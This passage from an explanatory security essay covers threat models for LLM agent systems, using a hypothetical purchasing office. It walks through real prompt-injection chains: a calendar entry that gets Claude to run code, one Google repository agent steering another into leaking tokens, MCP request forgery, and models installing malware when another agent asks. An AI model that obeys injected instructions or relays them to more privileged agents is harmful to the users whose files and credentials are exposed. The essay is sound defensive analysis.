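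*k*₂ = *H*(*k*₁)

and erases *k*₁. *H* is a function that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. If the second shop is dishonest, it can read *k*₂ but can't work out *k*₁, so it can't change the first shop's price without the owner noticing. Jansen and Karygiannis call this property forward integrity.

The method works because the owner checks the results at home, where the dishonest shop can't interfere. But the second shop can still falsify its own entry. And if the first shop secretly keeps *k*₁ and the agent later visits a partner of that shop, the two can rewrite the first price and everything recorded since.

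Signing the agent's code lets the next host detect changes to the code, but not to data the agent produced along the way. Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general solution to that problem in 1999, and neither did Amro in *Mobile Agent Systems, Recent Security Threats and Counter Measures* (2014). Amro mentions putting tamper-proof hardware in every host, but points out that this would limit where agents could go. NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's report in 2018 because technology had become much more complex, but its point about the host's power over a program still applies.

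Today's language-model agents don't usually move between computers, but a company that runs one on someone else's computer has a similar problem. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest restricting an agent's movements when a task is too sensitive for the available protections. The purchasing office could likewise rent a computer for the research agent and keep the email tool on a machine it owns.

### How much access does the attacker have?

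"Access to the machine" can mean anything from control of one running program to possession of the hardware. The table shows roughly what each kind of access allows.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| One process (a running program) | Read and change that program's memory, and use its permissions | Other processes, if the operating system keeps them apart |
| One user account | Change the account's files, and often its other running programs | A defence that runs under another account |
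| Administrator | Change almost any program or file on the machine | A defence on another machine |
| Physical possession | Remove the disk or attach hardware | Data on an encrypted disk, if the machine was switched off |

Malware can give an attacker more access than physical possession of the machine does. Someone who steals a switched-off laptop with an encrypted disk may get nothing from it, while malware on the same laptop could read every file as the owner works. This is why Chromium's developers recommend disk encryption against theft, and separate accounts for people who share a computer.

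Chrome's developers also plan for an attacker who controls part of the browser. Chrome displays web pages in "renderer" processes, which run code from websites and have fewer privileges than the rest of the browser. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. To save time, a processor carries out some instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. Spectre attacks make the processor read data that the program shouldn't see, and the attacker can work out the data from the timing of later operations.

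Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, last updated in 2021, concludes that the browser's developers must assume a web page's code can read everything in its own process, so checks inside that process can't keep one site's data secret from another site's code. Their main solution was to put different sites in different processes, which they conservatively estimated would use about 10% more memory. They also think it is safest to assume an attacker can change a renderer's memory, although this requires finding a further bug.

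The developers exclude attacks that read other processes' memory. They argue that the hardware and operating system must keep processes apart, and that a browser can do nothing if that separation fails. This is consistent with what they say about infected machines. An attacker in a renderer process has only that process's limited permissions, while malware running as the user can change the browser itself.

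The same approach would work for agents. If the content check is code inside the writing agent's process, an attacker who takes over the process can remove it. Running the broker as a separate process isn't enough if it shares the writing agent's account, because the attacker may be able to edit the broker's files. But if the broker has its own account, an attacker who controls only the agent's account can't change the broker or read its keys, so the premise that the defence is within the attacker's reach is false.

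This protection fails if the writing agent's account has administrator rights, or if the agent can send messages without using the broker. A flaw in the operating system could also let an attacker move from one account to the other. Even so, separate accounts take little effort to set up, and a developer who excludes "anyone with access to the machine" has no reason to use them.

### Limiting the damage

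*Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) objects to leaving compromised computers out of protocol design. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Arkko and Farrell argue that attackers have turned to easier targets, such as servers that store large amounts of personal data, because encryption now protects most traffic. They also argue that nobody can be sure every component is sound, even in a closed network. One of their examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that used USB ports to get into systems with no internet connection.

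Arkko and Farrell therefore advise designers to be suspicious of the other computers in an exchange, including those in their own system. Each should receive only the information it needs and have as little control over the others as possible. Their evidence is a long list of incidents, which shows that these compromises happen but not how often a company should expect one. They don't claim to have reached a strong conclusion.

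In the original guidelines, Rescorla and Korver assumed that all the computers in an exchange are sound, but they already noted that designers can limit the damage if one isn't. In a second draft, *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) proposed that designers assume only that the computer they are protecting is sound, and plan for the others to be compromised or to act against its interests. In the purchasing office, the coordinator's designers could then assume that machine 2 is sound, but would have to consider what happens if machine 1 isn't.

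The second draft also describes several ways to limit the damage:

- **Forward security.** The two machines use temporary keys for each connection and delete them afterwards. An attacker who captures machine 1 on Friday then can't decrypt traffic they recorded on Monday. This doesn't help if the research agent saved Monday's messages in a log, because the attacker can simply read the log.
- **Post-compromise security.** The machines keep renewing their keys, so an attacker who captured them once loses access after a while. This works against someone who has gone back to listening, but not against someone who still controls the machine.
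- **Short-lived keys.** If an attacker steals a key at a random moment, it will have half its lifetime left on average. That is about six months for a key that lasts a year, and 12 hours for one that lasts a day.
- **Keys that can be used but not copied.** Suppose a separate program holds the research agent's key and signs messages on request. An attacker who controls only the agent can ask for signatures, but has no key to take away once the company shuts them out.

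None of these measures stops an attacker who is still on machine 1 from sending false messages.

The drafts never became standards. Arkko and Farrell revised the second one in February 2021 and wrote a follow-up, *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (2021), but all three expired. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) closed its discussion programme on the subject in September 2022. In its announcement, the IAB (2022) called the topic important and left any change to the policy on security considerations to the IETF. As of May 2026, the IETF's records listed no replacement for Rescorla and Korver's guidelines.

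### Which machine has the attacker captured?

The table shows what happens to each of the purchasing office's defences if an attacker gains administrator access to machine 1, which runs only the research agent, or to machine 2, which runs everything else.

| Defence | Attacker controls machine 1 | Attacker controls machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Attacker can sign as the research agent, but not as the others | Attacker can make the broker accept any message |
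| List of permitted routes | Still limits the research agent to messaging the coordinator | Attacker can edit it |
| Format and content checks in the broker | Still run | Attacker can switch them off |
| Fixed list of email addresses | Still restricts the email tool | Attacker can edit it |
| Encryption between the machines | Attacker reads messages on machine 1 | Attacker reads messages on machine 2 |

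If an attacker takes control of machine 1, the agents on machine 2 face a peer attacker. The false messages carry valid signatures but still have to go through the broker, so the broker's checks matter more than before. The company can no longer rely on any check it installed on machine 1, such as one that scans web pages before the research agent reads them.

This attacker is also harder to stop than someone who edits the supplier's web page, because they can send the coordinator one version of a message after another and see how it replies. These conditions are much closer to those in which adaptive attacks defeated most content checks. The company should therefore rely more on exact defences, such as the list of email addresses. It also needs a way to cancel the research agent's key quickly.

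An attacker who controls machine 2 doesn't need to get a message past the broker. They can change the coordinator's instructions directly, copy the invoices, or send emails themselves. Only things outside machine 2 remain safe, such as the research agent's key and any logs the company has already copied elsewhere.

Moving the broker to a third machine would give only limited protection. An attacker on machine 2 couldn't edit the broker, but they would still control the coordinator, the database agent and the writing agent, and could pass information between them without going through the broker. The company would gain more by moving the final restriction on harmful actions off machine 2. For example, a mail server on another machine could hold the list of permitted addresses and refuse to send to any others. If machine 2 had no other outside connection, the attacker couldn't email the invoices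 to a stranger, but they could still send false figures to staff.

"Machine attackers are out of scope" is therefore too broad an exclusion. The broker's developers can reasonably exclude attackers on machine 2, because their software can't defend against them. But if they also exclude attackers on machine 1, they leave out a case in which the broker is useful, and people may never test whether it works there. An exclusion should name the machine and the level of access, as in "we make no claim if an attacker has administrator access to the machine that runs the broker".

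### Can secure hardware protect the defence?

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, lets a program run in memory that the machine's administrator and operating system can't read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one) in this way. If the broker ran in an enclave, an administrator of machine 2 shouldn't be able to read its keys or change its checks while it runs.

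Other computers need a way to tell that the enclave is genuine, and remote attestation provides one. The process has three main steps:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that is protected by the hardware.
3. The research agent's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. It sends messages only if both are right.

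Running the broker in an enclave removes the administrator from the trusted computing base for the broker's secrets and checks, but adds the chip, its maker and the attestation key. The administrator can still turn the broker off or withhold messages from it. They may also be able to restore an old copy of its stored message numbers, so it accepts old messages again. Protecting the broker does little to protect a coordinator outside the enclave, because the administrator can change the coordinator directly.

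Putting the coordinator in an enclave as well wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the hardware would correctly run a model that follows an instruction from the supplier's page. Arkko and Farrell similarly point out that attestation can show what software a server runs, but that the server's owner may still have different interests from the people who use it.

Enclaves also have weaknesses. In October 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker places a small device between the processor and a memory chip and records the data passing between them. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices but worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newer enclaves use. According to an article quoted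 in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel (its core). Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts the cost of the device at about $1,000.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Until the chip maker cancels a stolen key, the attacker may be able to sign a convincing report for a computer with no protection, so the damage can spread beyond the machine they touched. The researchers also showed that stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's attestation for the processors that run AI models, so a customer's work might run unprotected while appearing secure.

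Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail. A chip maker could put such physical attacks out of scope, but Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on why a company wants an enclave. If the purchasing office owns machine 2, keeps it in a locked room and worries about intruders from the internet, it loses little protection. If it rents machine 2 and wants protection from the cloud provider, it loses much of that protection, because the provider's staff can open the machine and control its operating system.

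Some attacks on enclaves need no physical access. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also lists a flaw that Google found in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which could let an attacker load malicious code. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update. A company that relies on an enclave should therefore check that the attestation report shows a fully patched machine, though this check would not have detected TEE.fail.

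## What if a message gives the attacker the machine or the network?

A threat model can reasonably exclude attackers who already control the machine a defence runs on, because the defence can't resist them. That reason doesn't apply to an attacker who starts with a web page and ends up running code, because the defence was still working during the earlier steps. The Microsoft Edge team drew this distinction when it counted the browser's use of the Downloads folder as a bug.

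### Working out what an attacker can gain

To draw the same distinction in a system of agents, we need to know what each attacker could end up with. Start with a set *S*₀ of the attacker's starting capabilities. Then list the possible steps, with what each step requires and what it gives. For example, if the research agent has a tool for running code, anyone who can decide which tools it calls gains the ability to run code on machine 1. Each round adds whatever has come within reach:

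*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ + everything gained by steps whose requirements are all in *S*ₙ

We repeat this until a round adds nothing new, and call the result *S*\*. The process must end because the list of capabilities is finite and the attacker never loses one.

Suppose a developer excludes attackers who have capability *E*. If *E* is in *S*₀, the exclusion covers this attacker. If *E* is in *S*\* but not in *S*₀, the attacker gained it during the attack, and the exclusion doesn't cover that path.

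Suppose the developers of the purchasing office's broker have written that attackers who control the machine are out of scope. The table shows what happens when an attacker can edit the supplier's page, first with a research agent that can run code and then with one that can't.

| Round | Research agent can run code | Research agent can only fetch pages and send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Edit the supplier's page | Edit the supplier's page |
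| 1 | Decide what the research agent writes and which tools it calls | The same |
| 2 | Run code on machine 1, and pass instructions to the coordinator | Pass instructions to the coordinator |
| 3 | Use the research agent's key, connect to anything machine 1 can reach, and steer the other two agents through the coordinator | Steer the other two agents through the coordinator |
| 4 | Look up invoices and send email | Look up invoices and send email |
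| 5 | Nothing new | Nothing new |

In the first case, the attacker can run code on machine 1 by round 2, so the exclusion doesn't cover this attack. If machine 2 also had a weakness that machine 1 could reach, the attacker would gain machine 2 in a further round. In the second case, the attacker never gains access to a machine, so the exclusion leaves nothing out, though the attacker may still get the invoices by email. The two cases differ by one tool, and the broker's developers may not know whether a customer has installed it.

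The method counts a step if it can succeed at all, even rarely, because attackers can often try again. If an injection works 10% of the time and the research agent reads the page 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent.

The result is only as reliable as the list of steps. Listing an impossible step creates some unnecessary work, but leaving out a possible one can make a dangerous system look safe.

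### A calendar entry that ran code

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disagreed about one such path. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes extensions that users install on their computers with one click. Each extension is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which offers tools to the model. According to LayerX, extensions run without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can access), so they can read files, use stored passwords and run commands.

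The researchers asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run some code. Claude passed these instructions to an extension that can run commands, and the code ran without a confirmation prompt.

LayerX argued that the flaw came from how Claude combines tools. Calendar entries can come from outsiders, and LayerX saw no legitimate reason to pass them to a tool that runs commands without the user's explicit agreement at least once. It estimated that the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rated it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of severity.

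Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic described the MCP feature as a local development tool. Users choose which servers to run, and the servers can reach only what users permit. A spokesperson added that the victim must have installed these tools intentionally and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

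The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the missing prompt may reflect the permission that Anthropic described. Anthropic also has a point about scale, because only people with this combination of tools and settings are exposed, and LayerX reported a demonstration without a success rate. The severity score is debatable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that LayerX's own researcher, Roy Paz, assigned it. Under version 3 of CVSS, an attack can score 10 only if it needs no action from the victim, and this one needed the user to ask Claude to act on the calendar.

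The comparison with third-party software is weak because an ordinary program runs instructions that its author wrote, whereas these instructions came from whoever wrote the calendar event. A user who trusts Claude and the extension's developer hasn't agreed to trust everyone who can send an invitation. The attacker started with the ability to add an event and took control of the machine two steps later. Anthropic can reasonably decline to protect a risky combination of settings, but the usual argument against defending a machine the attacker already controls doesn't justify that choice.

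A similar dispute followed in April. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX Security, another security company, found a flaw in Anthropic's original MCP code. Software built on this code could let a user supply the command that starts a local tool server, and the code would run any command it was given, even if no server started. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because a user had to approve the file change involved. It later updated its security policy to urge caution with such servers and said developers were responsible for securing their own code. OX Security objected that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a weakness in an official toolkit.

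MCP changed on 28 July 2026, in its largest revision since launch. Kale, who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves the enforcement of security from the protocol to the programs at each end and the people who write them. If Kale is right, companies that use MCP will have to close more of these paths themselves.

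### When another agent makes the request

Claude received its instructions from a calendar. In a system of agents, the same instructions can arrive as a request from a colleague, and models in 2025 were even less likely to refuse those. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether an attacker could make 18 models install malware on the computers that their agents ran on. They built three small applications:

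1. The attacker sent a malicious command directly to an agent that could use the computer's command line.
2. An ordinary user asked a question, and the agent looked up the answer in a collection of documents where the attacker had planted text.
3. One agent read the planted text and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it. The second agent had no contact with the user or with outside material.

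The direct command worked on 17 of the 18 models, the planted document on 15, and the request from another agent on all 18. Some models that had refused the command from a user or a document ran it when it came from another agent. In the second and third applications, the attacker could only add text to the documents and knew nothing about the inside of the models. When the attack worked, this content attacker gained control of the machine.

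These percentages are shares of models, so they don't measure how often a given attempt would work. The three applications also gave the agents different standing instructions, which may explain part of the difference between their results. The models date from July 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

Requests from other agents are still unsafe, even with newer models. The agents that leaked job applicants' data in the 2026 test by Peters-Gill and colleagues ran on GPT-5.2. A case at Google went further and ended with code running on a machine.

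### Two agents in Google's code repository

Google keeps its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. Malicious code in this repository could spread to the many teams that use the toolkit. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how a low-privileged agent in that repository could trigger a more powerful one. Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, reported the flaw to Google in June 2026 and published it in August.

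The first agent sorted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone may submit. It could read, label and comment on them. The second agent acted only on comments from trusted people, such as the repository's maintainers. But the first agent posted from an account with collaborator status, which the second agent's rules counted as trusted. Text planted in a pull request could therefore make the first agent write a comment that the second agent would obey.

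The rule about who could give orders worked as written. The comment did come from a collaborator's account, and a digital signature on it would also have been valid.

From there, the attacker's capabilities would have grown as follows:

1. Submit a pull request.
2. Decide what the first agent writes.
3. Give orders to the second agent.
4. Run code on the temporary machine where the second agent worked, because its settings didn't limit which commands it could run.
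5. Copy the access token on that machine.
6. Use the token to edit other people's comments and approve changes in the name of GitHub's automated account.

With these powers, an attacker could fake a review record to make it look as if a malicious change had passed review. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change (accept it into the code).

Pillar Security calls this attack the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Google's live repository used the vulnerable set-up, but Lisichkin tested the full attack chain only on a copy.

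Google fixed the underlying problems and credited Pillar Security, but declined to pay a reward. Its reward panel said that an attacker could use the stolen token to tamper with a pull request, but that GitHub wouldn't merge the change automatically after a bot's review. Google doesn't reward reports that "require social engineering to enable a supply chain security compromise". (Social engineering means deceiving a person into helping the attacker.) Google also told Pillar Security that other internal processes would have stopped the attack unless the attacker deceived someone.

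This is a better reason than a general exclusion of machine attackers, because it is based on a step that the attacker can't complete alone. The protection from that step depends on what the maintainer checks. A maintainer who rereads the code may spot the malicious change, but one who relies on the earlier comments and approvals is trusting what the attacker has faked.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an earlier case without such a step. The attacker needed only to open a public issue (a bug report or request) to compromise the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Pillar Security rated the flaw 10 out of 10.

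#### A second pair of agents

Over the weekend after Lisichkin discovered the first flaw, Google's developers added two more agents to the toolkit's repository. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote code to fix them when a trusted person asked. The agent that analysed issues again posted from the collaborator account, so it could ask for the code itself.

The fixing agent had a filter that allowed commands only if they began with the name of one of two programs. But one of these programs could start others, and the filter didn't inspect the files that the agent wrote. Lisichkin found that, just by opening an issue, someone could run code on the agent's machine and copy a long-lived access token and a Google Cloud key. The token's exact permissions weren't visible from outside, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have used it to change the main code.

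Google considered the impact reduced because code had to pass another internal review before entering the main codebase. It confirmed that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project set aside for managing GitHub. By 21 July it had confirmed a fix. When Pillar Security published its account on 3 August, Google hadn't yet decided whether to reward the report on these two agents.

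### Getting into the internal network

The research agent can't run code, but it can fetch web pages. If its fetching tool opens addresses inside the company as well as public ones, an attacker who steers the agent can send requests to systems that outsiders can't reach. The agent seemed safer in the table above because the attacker never gained a machine, but the table covers only the case where the tool opens nothing but public addresses.

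This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The affected servers built requests from an address or path that an agent supplied, without checking where the request would go. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found it in MCP servers from Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed it. Mohiuddin said in October 2026 that five US federal government servers, including one that handles veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings.

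Google's flaw was in a tool that connects agents to databases, and was rated 8.0 for severity. At JPMorgan, one documentation search tool checked each website against a list of permitted sites, but a second tool beside it fetched any address it received. The bank had copied the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so a later change introduced the weakness. Mohiuddin rated this finding medium.

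Mohiuddin also describes "protocol pivoting", a longer attack that crosses from one protocol to another, in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force under the surname Syed. An agent reads an injected instruction and uses an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task through a second protocol to another agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Defences that look at each protocol separately would miss the attack moving between them.

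Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec thinks this is essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"). This seems right as a description of how the attack begins. The name "protocol pivoting" describes what happens afterwards.

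The name could still affect what people fix. A team that calls the problem prompt injection may try to improve its content check. Google instead added lists of allowed and blocked addresses to limit where its server may connect, which works however the attacker words the instruction.

The evidence is also stronger for the server flaw than for the longer attack. Teams with no shared code fixed the same mistake, which supports Mohiuddin's claim that the problem is structural. The fixes don't show how often an attacker could complete every step across several agents and protocols. Syed leaves movement between protocols for further analysis, and had tested an automated detector only on purpose-built servers. Reports also differ on which organisations were involved. iXBT leaves out Tangerang and includes the security company Rapid7, whose flaw was rated only 2.7.

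An attacker who exploits SSRF can't read or change other people's traffic, so they have less power than a full network attacker. But they can send requests to internal services, which many companies leave without a password because they assume only their own machines can reach them. TLS wouldn't stop the attacker's request, because it comes from one of those machines.

### From a file to an agent

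An attacker can also start with limited access to a machine and use it to gain control over an agent. Suppose a contractor's account on machine 2 can edit the folder of email templates but can't open the invoices or send email. The contractor adds an instruction to a template. When the writing agent next opens the template, it may ask for the invoices and send them out.

Under the definitions used here, the contractor is a machine attacker because they can change files on a computer that runs an agent. But the browser makers' argument for excluding such people doesn't apply, because it is about someone who already has all the user's powers. The contractor has fewer powers than the agent and gains powers by steering it.

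Some files give more control than others. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues studied OpenClaw and similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). These agents keep their identity and preferences in text files, which the software loads into the system prompt, so anyone who can edit the files can write part of the model's standing instructions.

In the method, this adds a step from "can edit a file that an agent reads" to "can influence that agent". The company can remove the step by making templates and instruction files read-only for every account that doesn't need to change them. A developer who excludes everyone with access to machine 2 from the threat model may never consider this step.

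### Agents that have the machine from the start

The research agent in the first case had a tool for running code, but many current agents have far wider access. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that work with a user's files, email, calendar and command line. Some can install new skills from an online marketplace or change their own code. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

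Such an agent itself fits the definition of a machine attacker, because it can run code and change files on the computer it runs on. If its developers exclude everyone with machine access from the threat model, they also exclude the agent's own actions, including harmful mistakes it makes when no attacker is involved.

Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the model like an ordinary, untrusted user of an operating system. The software around the model then acts as the kernel, which decides what each user may do, and tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel. A security rule in the agent's standing instructions doesn't count as enforcement in this scheme, because it works only if the model follows it, and later text may cause the model not to.

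They tested four agents to see how close current products come to this: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside Nvidia's protective software. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. In all four, the code that controls file access also had the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities.

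The study didn't test attacks from one agent on another, and the agents selected for it had especially broad access. The study found that established techniques from operating systems could reduce many of the weaknesses, though some of the agents' features remain insecure by design.

### Which controls remove a step?

A company can block each path by removing one of its steps. The table shows how this could work in the purchasing office.

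| Control | What the company does | Step it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs the research agent's code in a container (a sealed-off environment) that holds no keys | From running code to controlling machine 1 or copying the key |
| Narrow permissions | Removes the code tool, or gives the database agent read-only access | From steering an agent to using a power it doesn't need |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Blocks connections from the research agent to internal addresses | From steering an agent to reaching internal services |
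| Approval outside the agents | Requires a manager to confirm certain emails from an account that no agent can use | From steering an agent to completing a harmful action |

These controls restrict what a program can do whether its instructions came from a message, a file or a tool's description, so they aren't message-level defences. Persuading a model doesn't remove them, because the operating system, the tool or the network enforces them.

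The filter on Google's fixing agent restricted the names of the programs the agent could start, but it needed to restrict what those programs could do. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with few powers instead of a person's account, and requiring something that an injected instruction can't forge before one agent can trigger a more powerful one.

Limits on outgoing traffic are also easy to get wrong. Syed explains that a server may check a website's name while it points to a public address, then connect after the attacker has switched it to an internal one. A permitted website can also redirect the server to an internal address. The server therefore has to check the actual address when it connects, and again after each redirect. The draft recommends adding limits in the operating system or container, which still apply if the server's own check is wrong.

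With the container and the traffic limits in place, we can apply the method again to the research agent that executes code. The attacker can still run code in the container, but can't reach machine 1's other files, the key or the internal network. They can also still decide what the research agent tells the coordinator, because reporting to the coordinator is the agent's job. Those reports go through the broker, where signatures don't help and a content check may miss the attacker's instruction. If it does, the fixed list of email addresses still keeps the invoices inside the company.

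Limits on outgoing traffic can't prevent every leak either, because the research agent has to reach the public web, and code running in its container can send a stranger whatever it finds in the container. The company should therefore keep confidential material out of the container, including the purchase history that a manager might paste into a request to save time.

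## How should the boundary be stated in a security argument?

A security argument has four parts. The claim is what a system protects and from whom. The evidence is what people have checked, such as test results, settings and source code, and the reasoning is why that evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are conditions that the reasoning depends on but the evidence doesn't establish. An exclusion such as "attackers on machine 2 are out of scope" limits the claim, but it usually also rests on an assumption, here that somebody keeps attackers off machine 2.

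An assurance case sets these parts out so that a reader can check each step. Its authors start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. They attach every assumption to the step that needs it. For the purchasing office, a small case might look like this:

- Claim: the writing agent can send email only to staff.
  - Email can leave machine 2 only through the email tool. Evidence: firewall settings that stop every other program from reaching a mail server.
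  - The tool refuses any address that isn't on the staff list. Evidence: its source code, and a test with outside addresses.
  - Only the IT department can change the list. Evidence: the file's permissions. Assumption: nobody else has administrator access to machine 2.

The reasoning is that if the three narrower claims are true, the broad one is true too. This layout also makes gaps easier to find. For example, an employee may have set their mailbox to forward everything to a private account, so an email to a staff address also leaves the company. The company could add an assumption that nobody does this, but it would be better to block forwarding on the mail server and list that setting as evidence.

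### What designers have to disclose

Rescorla and Korver wrote their guidelines partly because the security sections of earlier internet standards had been weak. Authors must describe which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", and which of the remaining attacks the protocol stops. At a minimum, they must consider eavesdropping, replay, insertion, deletion, modification, man-in-the-middle and denial-of-service attacks, so they can't exclude one of these by forgetting about it. They must also consider use across the whole internet without firewalls, even if only to explain why that is out of scope.

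The guidelines require authors to document the assumptions behind any authentication method. The model sentence for ordinary passwords says that the system is secure only to the extent that an attacker finds it difficult to guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters. The example then lists ways attackers obtain passwords. The purchasing office could similarly write that a signature identifies the research agent only to the extent that nobody else can use the key on machine 1. That is more useful than "messages are authenticated", because the administrator of machine 1 can see from it what to protect.

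Authors should also describe the residual risk, the risk that remains for users and operators once the protections are in place. It might come from a faulty implementation or from a failure in another protocol that this one depends on.

Rescorla and Korver ask for particular care where the failure of one system would compromise everything. They consider it appropriate to include compromised computers and physical attacks, which protocol designers normally leave out, in the threat model for a certificate authority, because its failure would let attackers impersonate many others. Machine 2 is in a similar position in the purchasing office, since it runs the broker and three of the four agents. The broker's developers may make no claim about attackers on that machine, but the company should explain in its own security argument how it keeps them out.

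### Turning assumptions into duties

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, provide a method for making somebody responsible for each assumption. The writer of a security specification first lists the threats, the organisation's security rules and the assumptions about the product's operating environment. The writer then divides the solution into objectives for the product and for its environment. If the writer assumes that the product is in a secure room, for example, an objective for the environment might require the product's operator to admit only administrators and the maintenance staff they accompany.

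Every threat, rule and assumption needs at least one objective that addresses it, and every objective must address at least one of them. An author who includes an assumption must therefore also state what the environment must do to make it true. If the evaluation covers the product's manuals, the manuals must describe the environment's objectives for the people who run the product.

Evaluators treat the assumptions as true and don't test them, so the Common Criteria allow assumptions only about the product's environment, not about its own behaviour. This rule would improve many security arguments about agents. Under it, the broker's developers may assume that the IT department controls administrator access to machine 2, but they have to demonstrate that their content check recognises injected instructions, because the check is part of the broker.

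If the content check uses a language model from another company, and that company won't supply the material needed to evaluate it, the developers can count the model as part of the environment. They must then add an objective that the model works as intended. This would at least expose the weak point, because no supplier can promise that a language model will recognise every injected instruction.

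The result of an evaluation is conditional. If the product meets its requirements and the environment achieves its objectives, there is assurance that the two together counter the threats. Under the standard, countering a threat can mean preventing an attack, making it less likely, or limiting the damage, for instance by keeping backups.

### A correct proof that left out a step

For years, Wi-Fi relied on an assumption that nobody was required to make true. In 2017, researchers published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK). Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that it affected the messages a device exchanges to join a protected Wi-Fi network. Other researchers had proved this exchange secure in 2005, and nobody had found a weakness in it in the 14 years between its introduction and KRACK.

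The device and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. After receiving the third, the device sends the fourth and installs the key. It then encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number that goes up by one each time. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again. An attacker between the two can therefore block the fourth message and make the device install the same key again, which resets the packet number to its starting value.

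The harm comes from using a number twice. In the most common form of Wi-Fi encryption, the cipher turns the key *k* and the packet number *n* into a stream of bits *S*(*k*, *n*), and combines the stream with the text *p* to produce the encrypted text:

*c* = *p* ⊕ *S*(*k*, *n*)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 for two bits that differ and 0 for two that match. If two packets have the same key and number, their streams are identical and cancel out:

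*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

An attacker who can guess one of the texts can now work out the other without the key.

Vanhoef points out that the attack doesn't contradict the proof. The proof established that the key stays secret and that the device and the access point can confirm each other's identity, and both remained true during the attack. But it didn't model when the device should install the key. Researchers had also proved the cipher secure, provided that no number repeats under the same key. The cipher relied on the exchange to meet that condition, which the proof of the exchange didn't cover.

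The standard's original text explained how devices should process some of the messages, but not when. A later amendment specified the timing, and devices that followed it were vulnerable to the attack. Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by rejecting a repeated third message. This protected them from this version of KRACK, but a related version still worked on both.

Repairing the key reinstallation flaw took several attempts. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found more ways to make devices reinstall keys and concluded that preventing this was harder than expected. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. Unlike traditional models, which treat encryption as perfect, it lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers.

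The purchasing office could make a similar mistake with its message numbers, because a proof that nobody can forge a signature doesn't cover a broker that loses its count when it restarts. The CaMeL agents that leaked job applicants' data had the same kind of gap where one agent handed over to the next.

### Four reasons behind one phrase

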